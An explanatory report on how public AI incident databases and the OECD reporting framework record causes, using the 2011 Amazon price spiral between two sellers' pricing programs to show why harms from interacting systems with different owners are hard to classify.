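# How AI incident databases classify causes, and why failures between interacting systems go unrecorded

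## What an AI incident record contains, and what an interaction failure is

An AI incident is an event in which one or more AI systems play a part in causing harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot made up. Since about 2020, several organisations have collected such incidents in public databases, as aviation authorities and computer-security teams have long done in their fields, hoping that developers and regulators will learn from them. Legislatures have since passed laws requiring some companies to report the most serious incidents to an authority. Every record in a given database has the same set of fields (the schema), and for many fields, whoever fills in the record must choose from a fixed list of categories (a taxonomy).

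Some harms fit this arrangement badly. Two systems with different owners can each do exactly what its owner wants and still, by responding to each other, leave somebody worse off. It is then unclear whose incident it is and what an editor should enter as its cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how a report should capture the contributions of several interacting systems.

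### How an event becomes a record

An incident enters a database only after somebody notices that something has gone wrong. Companies watch their AI systems with automatic monitors, but these miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Harms spread thinly over many people may never show up in a company's own data, and then they come to light only if someone affected complains, sues or talks to a journalist.

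The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public incident repository that relies mostly on news stories, court papers and voluntary submissions. Its editors first file each item as a "report" and then decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists the conditions: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. For the causal role, it uses a but-for test, which means asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event that meets the conditions gets a numbered record with a date, a title and a description of about 500 characters. Four more fields name the system's developer, its deployer, those harmed and the systems involved. Several reports can support one record.

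The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates similar work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify the thousand or so events related to AI as incidents, hazards or irrelevant. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title and record the type of harm, severity and other details.

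An editor or a language model can enter only what the journalist or litigant knew, and outsiders seldom know how one system works inside, let alone two. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the AIID and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. They add that even the companies concerned may lack the facts, because logs can be too sparse or may have been destroyed.

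Under a reporting regime, by contrast, the law names a party, usually the company that makes or runs the system, and defines the event that triggers a duty to report. The company then fills in a form from its own records and sends it to an authority. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger is a "serious incident", such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company has far better evidence than a newspaper reader, but only about its own system. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) compare public repositories, company feedback forms and legal duties, and find no dedicated and secure infrastructure for comprehensive reporting through any of them. They also warn that companies unsure of their liability may prefer to record less.

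None of these collections records every incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 records that the AIID added between May and July 2026, and about fifteen of them concern manipulated media in Kosovo. There are so many because reports about Kosovo's election led Atherton to go back through the local press, which had covered earlier cases that foreign media had mostly missed. Similarly, if a database holds few interaction failures, they may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them.

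### Harms, causes and near misses

A taxonomy can sort incidents by what happened to the victim or by why it happened. The AIID hosts both kinds. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms such as physical injury, financial loss and violation of rights. Another, Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies technical causes such as distributional bias.

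Interaction failures are no harder than other incidents to enter in a list of harms, because a financial loss can be recorded however many systems contributed to it. Their causes are harder to classify, because a list of technical defects has no obvious entry for a harm that occurred without one. Paeth and colleagues point out that the AIID already includes incidents in which AI led to harm "without technical failings", and that these fit awkwardly into the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme. Their examples are malicious uses, such as deepfakes, and effects on society at large, such as those of recommendation algorithms. In a deepfake fraud the software may work perfectly, but a classifier can still name the fraudster. An interaction failure may have neither a defect nor a wrongdoer, which makes it much less clear what a classifier should enter.

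Organizations also disagree about how to classify events that stop short of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but notes that, as of July 2025, no consensus definition existed. The OECD puts events that could plausibly lead to harm into a separate class, hazards, while the EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm. The AIID's editors accept a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The AIID classes risks not tied to an event as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces the need for this class to a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria for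 an incident.

These boundaries matter for interaction failures because a person may well step in before anyone loses anything. The failure then leaves an odd pattern in someone's logs, but no victim to report it.

### What counts as an interaction failure

An interaction failure is a harm or near miss that arises from how two or more systems respond to each other, whether or not any of them is faulty. The idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that owes much to Nancy Leveson. *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata* (2009) separates component failure accidents, in which a part fails, from system accidents, which come from tight coupling and complex interactions among the parts. On this account, accidents often result from "hazardous interactions among perfectly functioning components". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022)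 applies Leveson's first lesson to AI: high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component can always meet its specification and still be part of a dangerous system if the specification didn't cover how it combines with other components.

Who owns the systems makes a large practical difference. The simplest situation is an interaction among the components of one product. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a task by taking actions with limited human direction, may itself contain several models and sub-agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, observe that agents put such pieces together while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. That makes the failure hard to predict. It is still a failure inside one product, though, and a record that treats the product as a single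 system loses fairly little. (If one of the pieces is an outside service that another company runs, the case is no longer so simple.)

In a second situation, one owner runs many agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and must coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. They write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One agent's error can cascade to the others, or agents can reinforce each other's mistakes until they reach a false consensus. But a single organisation configures all the agents and can in principle read every log and switch any of them off.

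That is no longer possible when the systems have different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a sequel for the Australian government, distinguishes two such settings. In what it calls federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a trading platform. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In both settings, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can address. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident may also be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, none of whom sees them all.

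This report focuses on failures between systems with different owners, because they are the hardest to record. They are also hard to analyse with the methods engineers use for accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses Leveson's accident model, STAMP, in which an analyst maps a system as a hierarchy of control that includes managers and regulators, then identifies where one part can act on another and what feedback it receives. The method suits interactions well, but the paper leaves open how useful it is for AI. Using it across independent firms is also difficult because someone has to be in a position to draw the map.

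### The book-price example

A small, unusually well-documented case shows the mechanism. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his biology laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the other new copy's price as $2,198,177.95. The next day both prices had risen, and Eisen kept reloading the page until he could work out the rules behind them.

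The sellers called themselves profnath and bordeebook. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just below it. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Write P for bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Then:

- profnath's new price is 0.9983 × P;
- bordeebook's new price is 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.2684 × P.

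Each full round raises the price by nearly 27 per cent, so a starting price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ after n rounds. From $100 the price reaches about $1,078 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $1.35 million after forty. After fifty-two rounds it is $23.4 million, less than one round short of the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The $100 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have recorded the starting price, but the last ten rounds can be checked. Applying the unrounded multipliers to Gawker's figure for ten rounds gives a price within about fifty dollars of the peak. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports that profnath had noticed. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's.

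If the product of the two multipliers is above 1, prices climb without limit, and if it is below 1, they fall towards zero. Each rule is harmless against a rival whose price stays fixed. If that price were $100, profnath's program would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. An engineer who tested either program against such a rival would find nothing wrong with it. Both programs are causes under the but-for test, since the spiral stops if either one is removed.

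Each program also did what its owner had set it to do. Eisen had to infer the owners' aims from the prices, but his guesses are plausible. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below every other new copy. Bordeebook probably did not have the book and planned to buy Profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, relying on its better record of customer ratings to attract the order. It therefore had to charge more than Profnath to make a profit.

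Both programs arguably did have a fault. Eisen notes that they lacked any built-in sanity check on the prices they produced, and a simple ceiling in either would have ended the climb. The case could therefore be described as two ordinary design defects, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the words "no fault". But the price rose because each program took the other's output as its input, and an investigator who entered "no price ceiling" twice under "cause" would leave that out, even though both entries would be true.

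Eisen reports no sale at these prices, so the real episode was at most a near miss. This example adds an invented buyer so that there is a harm to record. A university library has a program that automatically buys the cheapest new copy of any book a lecturer requests. A request for *The Making of a Fly* arrives ten rounds after the price was $100, when bordeebook is charging $1,078 and profnath's program has just cut its own price to $1,076. The library's program buys profnath's copy, and the library loses about $976 compared with the earlier price. Like the sellers' programs, the library's program has followed its instructions.

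The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its outputs. As far as anyone can tell from the prices, the 2011 programs only multiplied by a constant and inferred nothing, so they don't meet that definition. Suppose, as a second assumption, that both had learned their multipliers from past sales. They would then meet it, and the arithmetic would stay the same. The databases already include pricing software. The AIID's Incident 1559, for example, concerns an allegation that a fuel-pricing product enabled Californian petrol stations to coordinate higher prices.

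### Four questions for a schema

Whether a repository or a reporting form could hold the library's loss, and not merely mention it, comes down to four questions.

1. Can a record list several systems, each with its own owner?
2. Can it say how those systems affected each other?
3. Can it record a harm without a fault in any one system?
4. Can it draw on evidence from more than one owner?

The first two are easy to confuse. A field that accepts both pricing programs is enough for the first, but the entry would look the same if one of the programs had played no part in the failure. The second requires a place to record that each program set its price as a multiple of the other's, and that the product of the two multipliers was more than 1. Free text is enough for a single case, but counting such cases, or finding them among a thousand others, requires a category.

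The answer to the third question depends largely on whether the harm has to result from a malfunction or can result from use alone. The OECD definition of an incident covers the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more systems, so the library's loss could qualify even if every program worked properly. But a compulsory field for what went wrong with "the system" would push whoever filled it in towards blaming one program.

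The fourth question concerns evidence more than form design, and adding a field to the form cannot help if the answer is "no". Eisen could reconstruct the spiral because both sellers' prices were on one public page, where he could compare them to the sixth digit. If the programs had negotiated in private messages, an outsider would have seen only the library's bill, and each seller would have had half of the exchange. Even pooled logs can be hard to read together. Pustozerova and colleagues list delays, inconsistent clocks and data that differ between copies among the technical problems of reporting on agents that run in parallel. An investigator of the book-price spiral would need the correct order of the price changes to tell which program was responding to which.

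## The AI Incident Database and the three taxonomies applied to it

The AIID keeps the account of an incident separate from the analysis of its causes. Its editors write a core record, which names the parties and systems involved and describes the event in a paragraph but has no separate field for a cause. Other groups then classify the finished records for their own purposes. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* page names three taxonomies: a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), and a set of categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that MIT researchers compiled from earlier lists. The core record can describe a failure between interacting systems fairly well, but the taxonomies, which let researchers count and compare incidents, mostly cannot record one.

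### What the core record can hold

The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". The harm is "alleged" because editors summarise what sources report and do not rule on who is right. "Implicated" is a fairly weak requirement. Atherton and McGregor explain that the system must have played an important role in the chain of events but "need not be the sole or dominant cause", and that listing it does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect. An editor can therefore list two systems as implicated in the same harm even if both worked as intended. The library's loss in the book-price example would probably qualify, because it came from a specific purchase with a specific cost, and the price would not have reached $1,076 without both sellers' programs.

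The real episode of 2011 is harder to classify because the rule requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. Profnath's owner apparently noticed the price and reset it, but the AIID's notion of a system can include human operators, so an editor could see this as the system correcting itself. However, buyers avoided harm mainly because nobody was willing to pay $1.7 million for the book, which had nothing to do with either program.

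The fields for developer, deployer, harmed party and implicated system all draw on one registry of names, and each can hold several entries. For example, Incident 884 concerns an alleged Russian disinformation campaign against candidates in the 2024 US elections. The AI Incident Database lists Valery Korovin, Aleksandr Dugin and the Russian military intelligence agency GRU as both developers and deployers. An editor could fill in the four fields for the library's loss like this.

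| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Pricing software developers; purchasing software developers |
| Alleged deployer | profnath; bordeebook; the university library; online booksellers |
| Alleged harmed party | The university library; libraries |
| Implicated systems | profnath's pricing program; bordeebook's pricing program; the library's purchasing program; pricing software |

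The fields can record every owner and every program, but they don't link an entry in one field to an entry in another. In this case the programs' names show who ran them, because the products' names are unknown. If the sellers had used two commercial products, the fields would not show which seller used which.

Researchers also can't find incidents involving several systems by looking for records with several entries under implicated systems. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pair each specific name with broader classes, so that similar incidents turn up in the same search. An incident involving only ChatGPT can therefore have entries for ChatGPT, large language models and chatbots. The field can include things that aren't AI, such as transit systems and legal workflows. Many older records have few or no entries, and editors who revise one for another reason don't have to add the missing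 ones.

The database stores some relations, but none of them describes a relation within a single incident. The page for each company or product lists the other names that appear in the same incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn that this shows only a shared context, and that nobody should infer ownership, partnership or control from it. Editors can also record an explicit relation between two names in the registry, but it describes how the two entities are related in general. A "related incident" link joins two separate incidents.

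That leaves the free-text description of about 500 characters. The whole mechanism of the book-price example fits into fewer than 350:

> A pricing program run by the Amazon seller profnath reportedly set the price of a biology book at 0.9983 times the price charged by another seller, bordeebook, whose own program charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Both prices therefore rose by nearly 27 per cent a round. After ten rounds, a university library's purchasing program bought profnath's copy for $1,076, about $976 more than its price before the first round.

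A careful editor can describe how the systems affected each other, but no filter will find that description. Someone looking for similar cases would have to guess the wording that other editors had chosen. The editors' template may also discourage such descriptions, because it has one actor operating one system in a setting "where it" did something, although editors are meant to adapt it. The introduction on the AI Incident Database website likewise gives "a trading algorithm" that causes a market crash as a typical incident, which attributes the crash to a single program.

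Interactions between pricing programs are also hard to classify as incidents. When a source contains only a general complaint about pricing, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to look for a bounded deployment and traceable transactions. If the source offers only a statistical pattern, they want it filed as an issue. Paeth and colleagues described a broader practice in 2024, under which the AIID indexed harms to society as incidents even where no individual had visibly suffered. If two programs' interaction costs thousands of shoppers a few cents each, an editor could justify filing it as either an incident or an issue.

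### CSETv1: a taxonomy of harm with one question about interaction

CSET's current taxonomy, CSETv1, contains the only field on the AIID that is specifically about interaction, but its main purpose is to establish whether an incident involved harm from AI and, if so, what kind. Under the definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, harm from AI requires four things: an affected party, a harm or the risk of one, an AI system, and behaviour by that system that can be "directly linked" to the harm.

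Tangible harm means observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of civil liberties, usually cannot be observed directly and depends more on social norms. Two annotators independently classified each incident. CSET then had the results peer-reviewed and checked a random selection before publication.

A harm that two systems produced between them can count as "directly linked" to each of them. Annotators following the field list on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page answer "yes" if they can link the technology's behaviour to the harm and the harm might not have occurred had the technology acted differently. This is a loose form of the but-for test, and both sellers' programs meet it.

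One of the roughly sixty other fields is the question "Was the AI interacting with another AI?" According to the accompanying note for annotators, this "happens very rarely but is possible". Its examples are two chatbots in conversation and a crash between two autonomous vehicles.

The library's loss is easy to code under CSETv1:

- **Sector:** wholesale and retail trade.
- **Physical objects:** no, since the programs only set prices and place orders.
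- **AI system:** yes, if the programs learned their multipliers. For the 2011 originals an annotator might enter "maybe", the answer CSET prescribes when it is hard to tell AI from a rule-based system.
- **Tangible harm:** yes, a financial loss to an identifiable entity.
- **Autonomy:** level 1, because no human oversaw the programs as they ran.
- **Designed to do harm:** no.
- **Interacting with another AI:** yes.

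This is a better result than either of the other taxonomies gives, because a researcher could filter for the last answer and find the case. However, the answer records only that the systems came into contact, not what part the contact played in the incident. If a driverless car ran into the back of another that was waiting correctly at a red light, the annotator would presumably also answer "yes", although a car with a human driver would have been hit in the same way. The question also refers to "the AI" in the singular, and there is no field for identifying the other system.

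The note's "very rarely" is some evidence that interaction failures are uncommon, since its writers had read many incident reports. But those cases had all reached the press, and the work ended before AI agents were in wide use. CSET says its team applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The MIT project described below counts 1,600 incidents in the AIID, so more than four-fifths have no answer to the question about another AI. The AIID's CSETv1 charts show sectors, autonomy levels and the basis of discrimination, but not how often annotators answered "yes" to that question.

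An earlier edition did have a field for causes, which CSET applied to about 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists three "causative factors within AI system". *Specification* (45 incidents) means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator wanted. *Robustness* (35) means that it operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, and *assurance* (16) means that nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it ran. Annotators could choose more than one factor, and they marked another 22 incidents as unknown or unclear.

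All three factors loosely fit the book-price example. Neither seller wanted to charge millions, each program went wrong because of its input, and both ran for days before anyone stepped in. "Robustness" is perhaps the best match, since each program took the other's price as an input. But an annotator who chose it would group the case with a camera system that fails in fog. The categories are broad enough to include an interaction failure, but a reader could not identify one from the results. CSETv1 dropped the field that recorded these factors.

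### Goals, Methods and Failures: inferring a technical cause

GMF is the only taxonomy on the AIID devoted to technical causes. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor assume that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed, and propose a procedure for making an informed guess.

An annotator first labels the system's goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then labels the likely method, drawing on general technical knowledge and the methods used by systems in earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses the goal and method to identify possible causes of the failure. Each label comes with a supporting passage from the report and, if needed, a comment explaining the choice.

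Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the procedure on Incident 72, in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The news report makes clear that the system's goal was translation, and it also mentions neural networks. Two earlier incidents with translation software, one of them about gender bias in Google Translate, point to known problems with training data. The annotator lists the failures as "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data" without anyone having examined Facebook's system.

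Because so much of this is inference, annotators mark each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. Pittaras and McGregor report that slightly more than half of all labels in the first 41 incidents were only "potential". Annotators can assign more than one failure cause to an incident under GMF, and the average incident had 3.78. By 2024 annotators had covered 188 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues.

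The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows the five commonest failures of each kind.

| "Known" failure | Incidents | "Potential" failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
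| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these eight distinct labels describes a relation between systems, and neither does "Concept Drift", which Pittaras and McGregor use as an example. A rarer label for interactions may exist, but it would be in the table if it applied to more than 36 incidents as a known failure or more than 15 as a potential one.

For the library's loss, an annotator would have to find or coin a label for pricing as a goal. GMF already has labels for the method: "Regression" would fit if the programs had learned their multipliers from past sales, and "Conditional Logic" if somebody had typed them in. The most likely label for the failure is "Generalization Failure", which means that a system does badly on inputs unlike those it was built for. Neither program was built for a rival that charged thousands for a textbook. That label is defensible,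 but like writing "no price ceiling" for each program, it leaves out where the strange inputs came from. GMF allows a failure to have several causes, but that doesn't solve the problem. In Pittaras and McGregor's example, a system has biased data and is also too opaque for anyone to diagnose the bias, so both causes are properties of the same system.

GMF does, however, allow an annotator to add the missing label. Pittaras and McGregor deliberately set no fixed list of goals, methods or failures, so that labels could be added as evidence accumulated. Incidents that needed new labels took 20 to 30 minutes to annotate, compared with about three to five for the rest, but that is still manageable. The bigger obstacle may be the procedure, in which annotators consult earlier incidents for ideas about the cause. If none of those records mentions an interaction, the next annotator is less likely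 to think of one.

Some interaction failures may never receive a GMF label. Paeth and colleagues suggest that annotators need not apply the taxonomy to incidents without a technical failing, though the editors have kept open a discussion of how to handle non-technical causes. These labelling decisions matter in practice because the AIID's "Risk Checklists" tool uses GMF to retrieve past incidents by the goals, methods and failures of the systems involved. A company about to release a pricing program could search it for failures of similar software. If annotators had skipped the library's loss, the tool would not find it. If they had filed it under "Generalization Failure", the company would learn to test its program on unusual prices, which might not include prices that its own program had caused.

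### The MIT taxonomies: one main cause and one kind of risk

The MIT categories have by far the widest coverage, because language models apply them. They were not designed for incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Risk Repository contains more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks. Its causal taxonomy sorts them by who or what causes the risk, whether on purpose, and when. Simon Mylius later used the same categories to classify AIID incidents automatically. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave these totals in July 2026:

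| Variable | Category | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 |
| | Human | 281 |
| | Other | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 |
| | Intentional | 416 |
| | Other | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 |
| | Pre-deployment | 22 |
| | Other | 8 |

The counts for each variable add up to 988 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the Initiative's AI Incident Tracker now covers 1,600 AIID incidents, so the totals on the AIID's page include about 62 per cent of them. Of those 988, the classifier attributed 71 per cent to AI, 28 per cent to humans and under 1 per cent to anything else. Most of the missing incidents are probably recent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the proportion attributed to humans rising every year since 2021, and MIT's overview of the tracker's classifications puts 57 per cent of the incidents from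 2025 under malicious actors. A full count would therefore most likely attribute a smaller share of incidents to AI and a larger share to humans.

"Entity" means whatever a source presents as the *main cause* of the risk. A classifier chooses "AI" if the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, "human" if it comes from something like poor training data or deliberate misuse, and "other" if the main cause is neither or is ambiguous. Choosing a main cause fits poorly with the core record, in which editors list every system that played an important role and deliberately avoid saying which mattered most. A language model then assigns a main cause based on the same reports.

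The book-price example can be classified despite this wording. The two sellers' programs are equally necessary causes of the library's loss, so neither is the main one, but both are AI systems and the classifier can enter "AI" without choosing between them. That answer is correct but nearly useless, because it would be the same if a single program had misread a single price. Intent would be "unintentional" and timing "post-deployment", as for hundreds of other incidents. The classifier has to choose only when the causes include both a person and a program. Suppose that bordeebook's owner had set the price by hand each day, using the same multiplier. The arithmetic would be the same, but the classifier would have to decide whether the person or the program was the main cause, or enter "other".

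The domain taxonomy has a category for failures between interacting systems, but only in a newer version than the one on the AIID's page. The taxonomy divides risks into seven domains and then into subdomains. The AIID's page defines 23 subdomains, ending with 7.5 on the welfare and rights of AI systems, and none is about several systems acting on each other. *Scalable AI incident classification*, an announcement on the AIID's blog, also gives 23. MIT's own site now has 24. Slides on the website of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduce the newer version and credit MIT's site for it. They show "Multi-agent risks" as a sixth subdomain in the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, and the other five match the older version.

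The number of incidents with the new label is less clear, but it must be small. In its written commentary on the tracker's view of all 24 subdomains, MIT gives no figure for multi-agent risks, but states that the "overwhelming majority" of incidents in that domain fall under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The AIID's page gives older but more precise counts of 261 incidents in the domain and 253 in 7.3, which left eight for every other kind of system failure.

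One reason may be that each incident gets only one subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) confirms that the language models had to select a single category in each taxonomy. The library's loss fits "Multi-agent risks" very well, but it also fits "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. A news story about a textbook priced at $23 million would probably focus on how badly the software performed. A model that reads such a story could reasonably choose "Lack of capability or robustness", and the incident would then not be recorded as a multi-agent risk.

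The same update describes a pilot test of the classifier. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the reports in the AIID, and then agreed on a consensus label for each. Eight language models classified the same ten. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On subdomains, the best models' agreement with the consensus was about one incident lower than the reviewers' agreement with each other. This is good evidence that a model can apply the categories roughly as a person would. It is a weak test for multi-agent risks, because ten incidents with one subdomain each leave at least 14 of the 24 subdomains untested. Agreement on "entity" was also easy to reach because the label distinguishes so little.

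MIT suggests an improvement that would help here. In future work, a model could score how relevant every category is to an incident instead of picking the best one. The book-price case might then score high on robustness and on multi-agent risks, and a researcher could find it under either. (The pilot report proposes this for the seven broad domains, but the same idea would work for subdomains.)

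The tracker also rates the severity of 13 types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that this scale applies to individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. The scale would also miss a small rise in prices across a whole market.

### Naming the responsible parties

Even if a taxonomy cannot express how systems interacted, a record might still be useful because it names everyone whose system was involved. Someone could then ask those owners for an explanation, though this may not lead to anything. The core record is better at naming them than CSET's first edition, which allowed at most three responsible parties per incident.

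*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 related reports, focusing on incidents that drew a public response. It found that having identifiable responsible parties does not necessarily increase accountability. Whether and how anyone responds depends heavily on who built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. The typical incidents in the study range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, and in most of these it is fairly obvious whom to ask. Accountability is probably weaker for interaction failures, where each owner can truthfully say that its own system worked as intended and point to the other. The study did not test this, and it examined public responses rather than whether anyone established the cause.

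The AIID's separate lists could make such evasion a little easier. Someone reading a record that names profnath, bordeebook and the library as deployers would know to question all three, but not what to ask each of them. The record also puts the library in two fields, as a deployer and as the harmed party. That is accurate, since the library's own program placed the order, but a hasty reader might conclude that the library was solely to blame.

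### What classifiers can learn from news reports

The AIID's editors and contributors have a good answer to much of this criticism, because they never meant any one taxonomy to be complete. The AIID accepts schemes from outside groups, checks them for quality and leaves responsibility for them with the contributors, so a group can contribute a scheme that covers interactions even if existing ones ignore them. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* presents the AIID version of its taxonomy as one customisation of a general framework, and Paeth and colleagues describe it as an illustration of what annotation can do. Anyone could also apply a new scheme to past incidents, because the AIID keeps the full text of its reports.

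The amount of work used to be a serious objection to this. CSET assigned two annotators to each incident and covered nearly 300 incidents in two years, and CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* later counted 279 new ones since the start of 2025. GMF annotators fell behind too. But MIT's tracker shows that language models can now process the whole database. Somebody could have a model answer CSET's old question about interaction for all 1,600 incidents, along with a second question about whether the interaction contributed to the harm. The results would need checking by hand, but they would give a first estimate of how many unlabelled interaction failures the AIID already contains.

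Such an estimate would still depend on what reporters wrote, and Pittaras and McGregor point out that outsiders seldom know the cause. Atherton and McGregor also warn that the AIID probably over-represents prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage, and under-represents harms inside private organisations or during ordinary administration. Unnoticed overcharging between two firms' purchasing and pricing programs would be one of these under-represented harms.

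Other public repositories only partly solve this problem. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository has a wider scope. The sellers' programs of 2011 would count as automation whether or not they had learned anything, which removes one of the doubts about the book-price example. But Paeth and colleagues note that the AIAAIC Repository, like the OECD's monitor, draws on much the same kind of public report as the AIID, although with different methods and tools. Its editors would therefore know no more about how two systems behaved, even if they used different fields. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that existing databases lack the detail and common structure needed for consistent analysis, and proposes a unified schema with new fields, including one for severity. Common fields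 would make repositories easier to compare, but would help less with recording causes, because usually nobody outside the companies has the facts to enter.

A taxonomy of interactions could borrow GMF's distinction between "known" and "potential". For the real book-price spiral, an annotator could mark the interaction as "known" because both sellers' prices were public. If the programs had negotiated in private, most annotators would have no reason to suspect an interaction, and one who did could mark it only as "potential".

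## The OECD reporting framework and its optional question about interacting systems

Most taxonomies on the AIID have no category for failures between interacting systems, but the OECD's common reporting framework has a field for them. The framework lists 29 criteria that a report of an AI incident can cover. Criterion 24 is a checkbox for incidents "linked to interaction of multiple AI systems". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers the list to governments as a shared format for both compulsory and voluntary reports. However, criterion 24 is optional, and the OECD's own public database does not display it.

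### A definition that covers interaction

The framework rests on definitions that the OECD published a year earlier. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or "series of events" in which "one or more AI systems" cause at least one of these harms, directly or indirectly, through their development, their use or a malfunction:

- injury or harm to people's health;
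- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property, and the victim can be an organisation, so the library's $976 in the book-price example qualifies.

Perset and Aranda explain in a note that incidents can arise from the interaction between two or more systems, including AI agents, so "one or more AI systems" doesn't refer only to several systems failing in the same event. They attach a similar note to their definition of a hazard.

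The word "indirectly" matters just as much here. The library bought its copy from profnath and never dealt with bordeebook, whose program contributed to the loss only by raising the price that profnath's program then undercut. A definition limited to direct causes might leave out bordeebook's program.

The definition includes the phrase "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one. A price spiral that costs thousands of shoppers a few cents each can therefore count as an incident, but someone has to notice that the small losses are connected.

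The real episode of 2011, in which nobody bought the book, is also easier to classify here than under the AIID's rule on near misses. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, whatever prevented the damage. No sensible buyer would have paid $23 million, but a hurried one might have paid a few hundred dollars while the price was still climbing. The episode is therefore a hazard, provided that the programs count as AI.

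### From 88 candidates to 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues started with 88 candidate criteria drawn from four existing resources. These were the AIID with its CSETv1 and GMF taxonomies, the OECD's portal on product recalls, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, which helps policymakers describe a system and the setting in which it operates.

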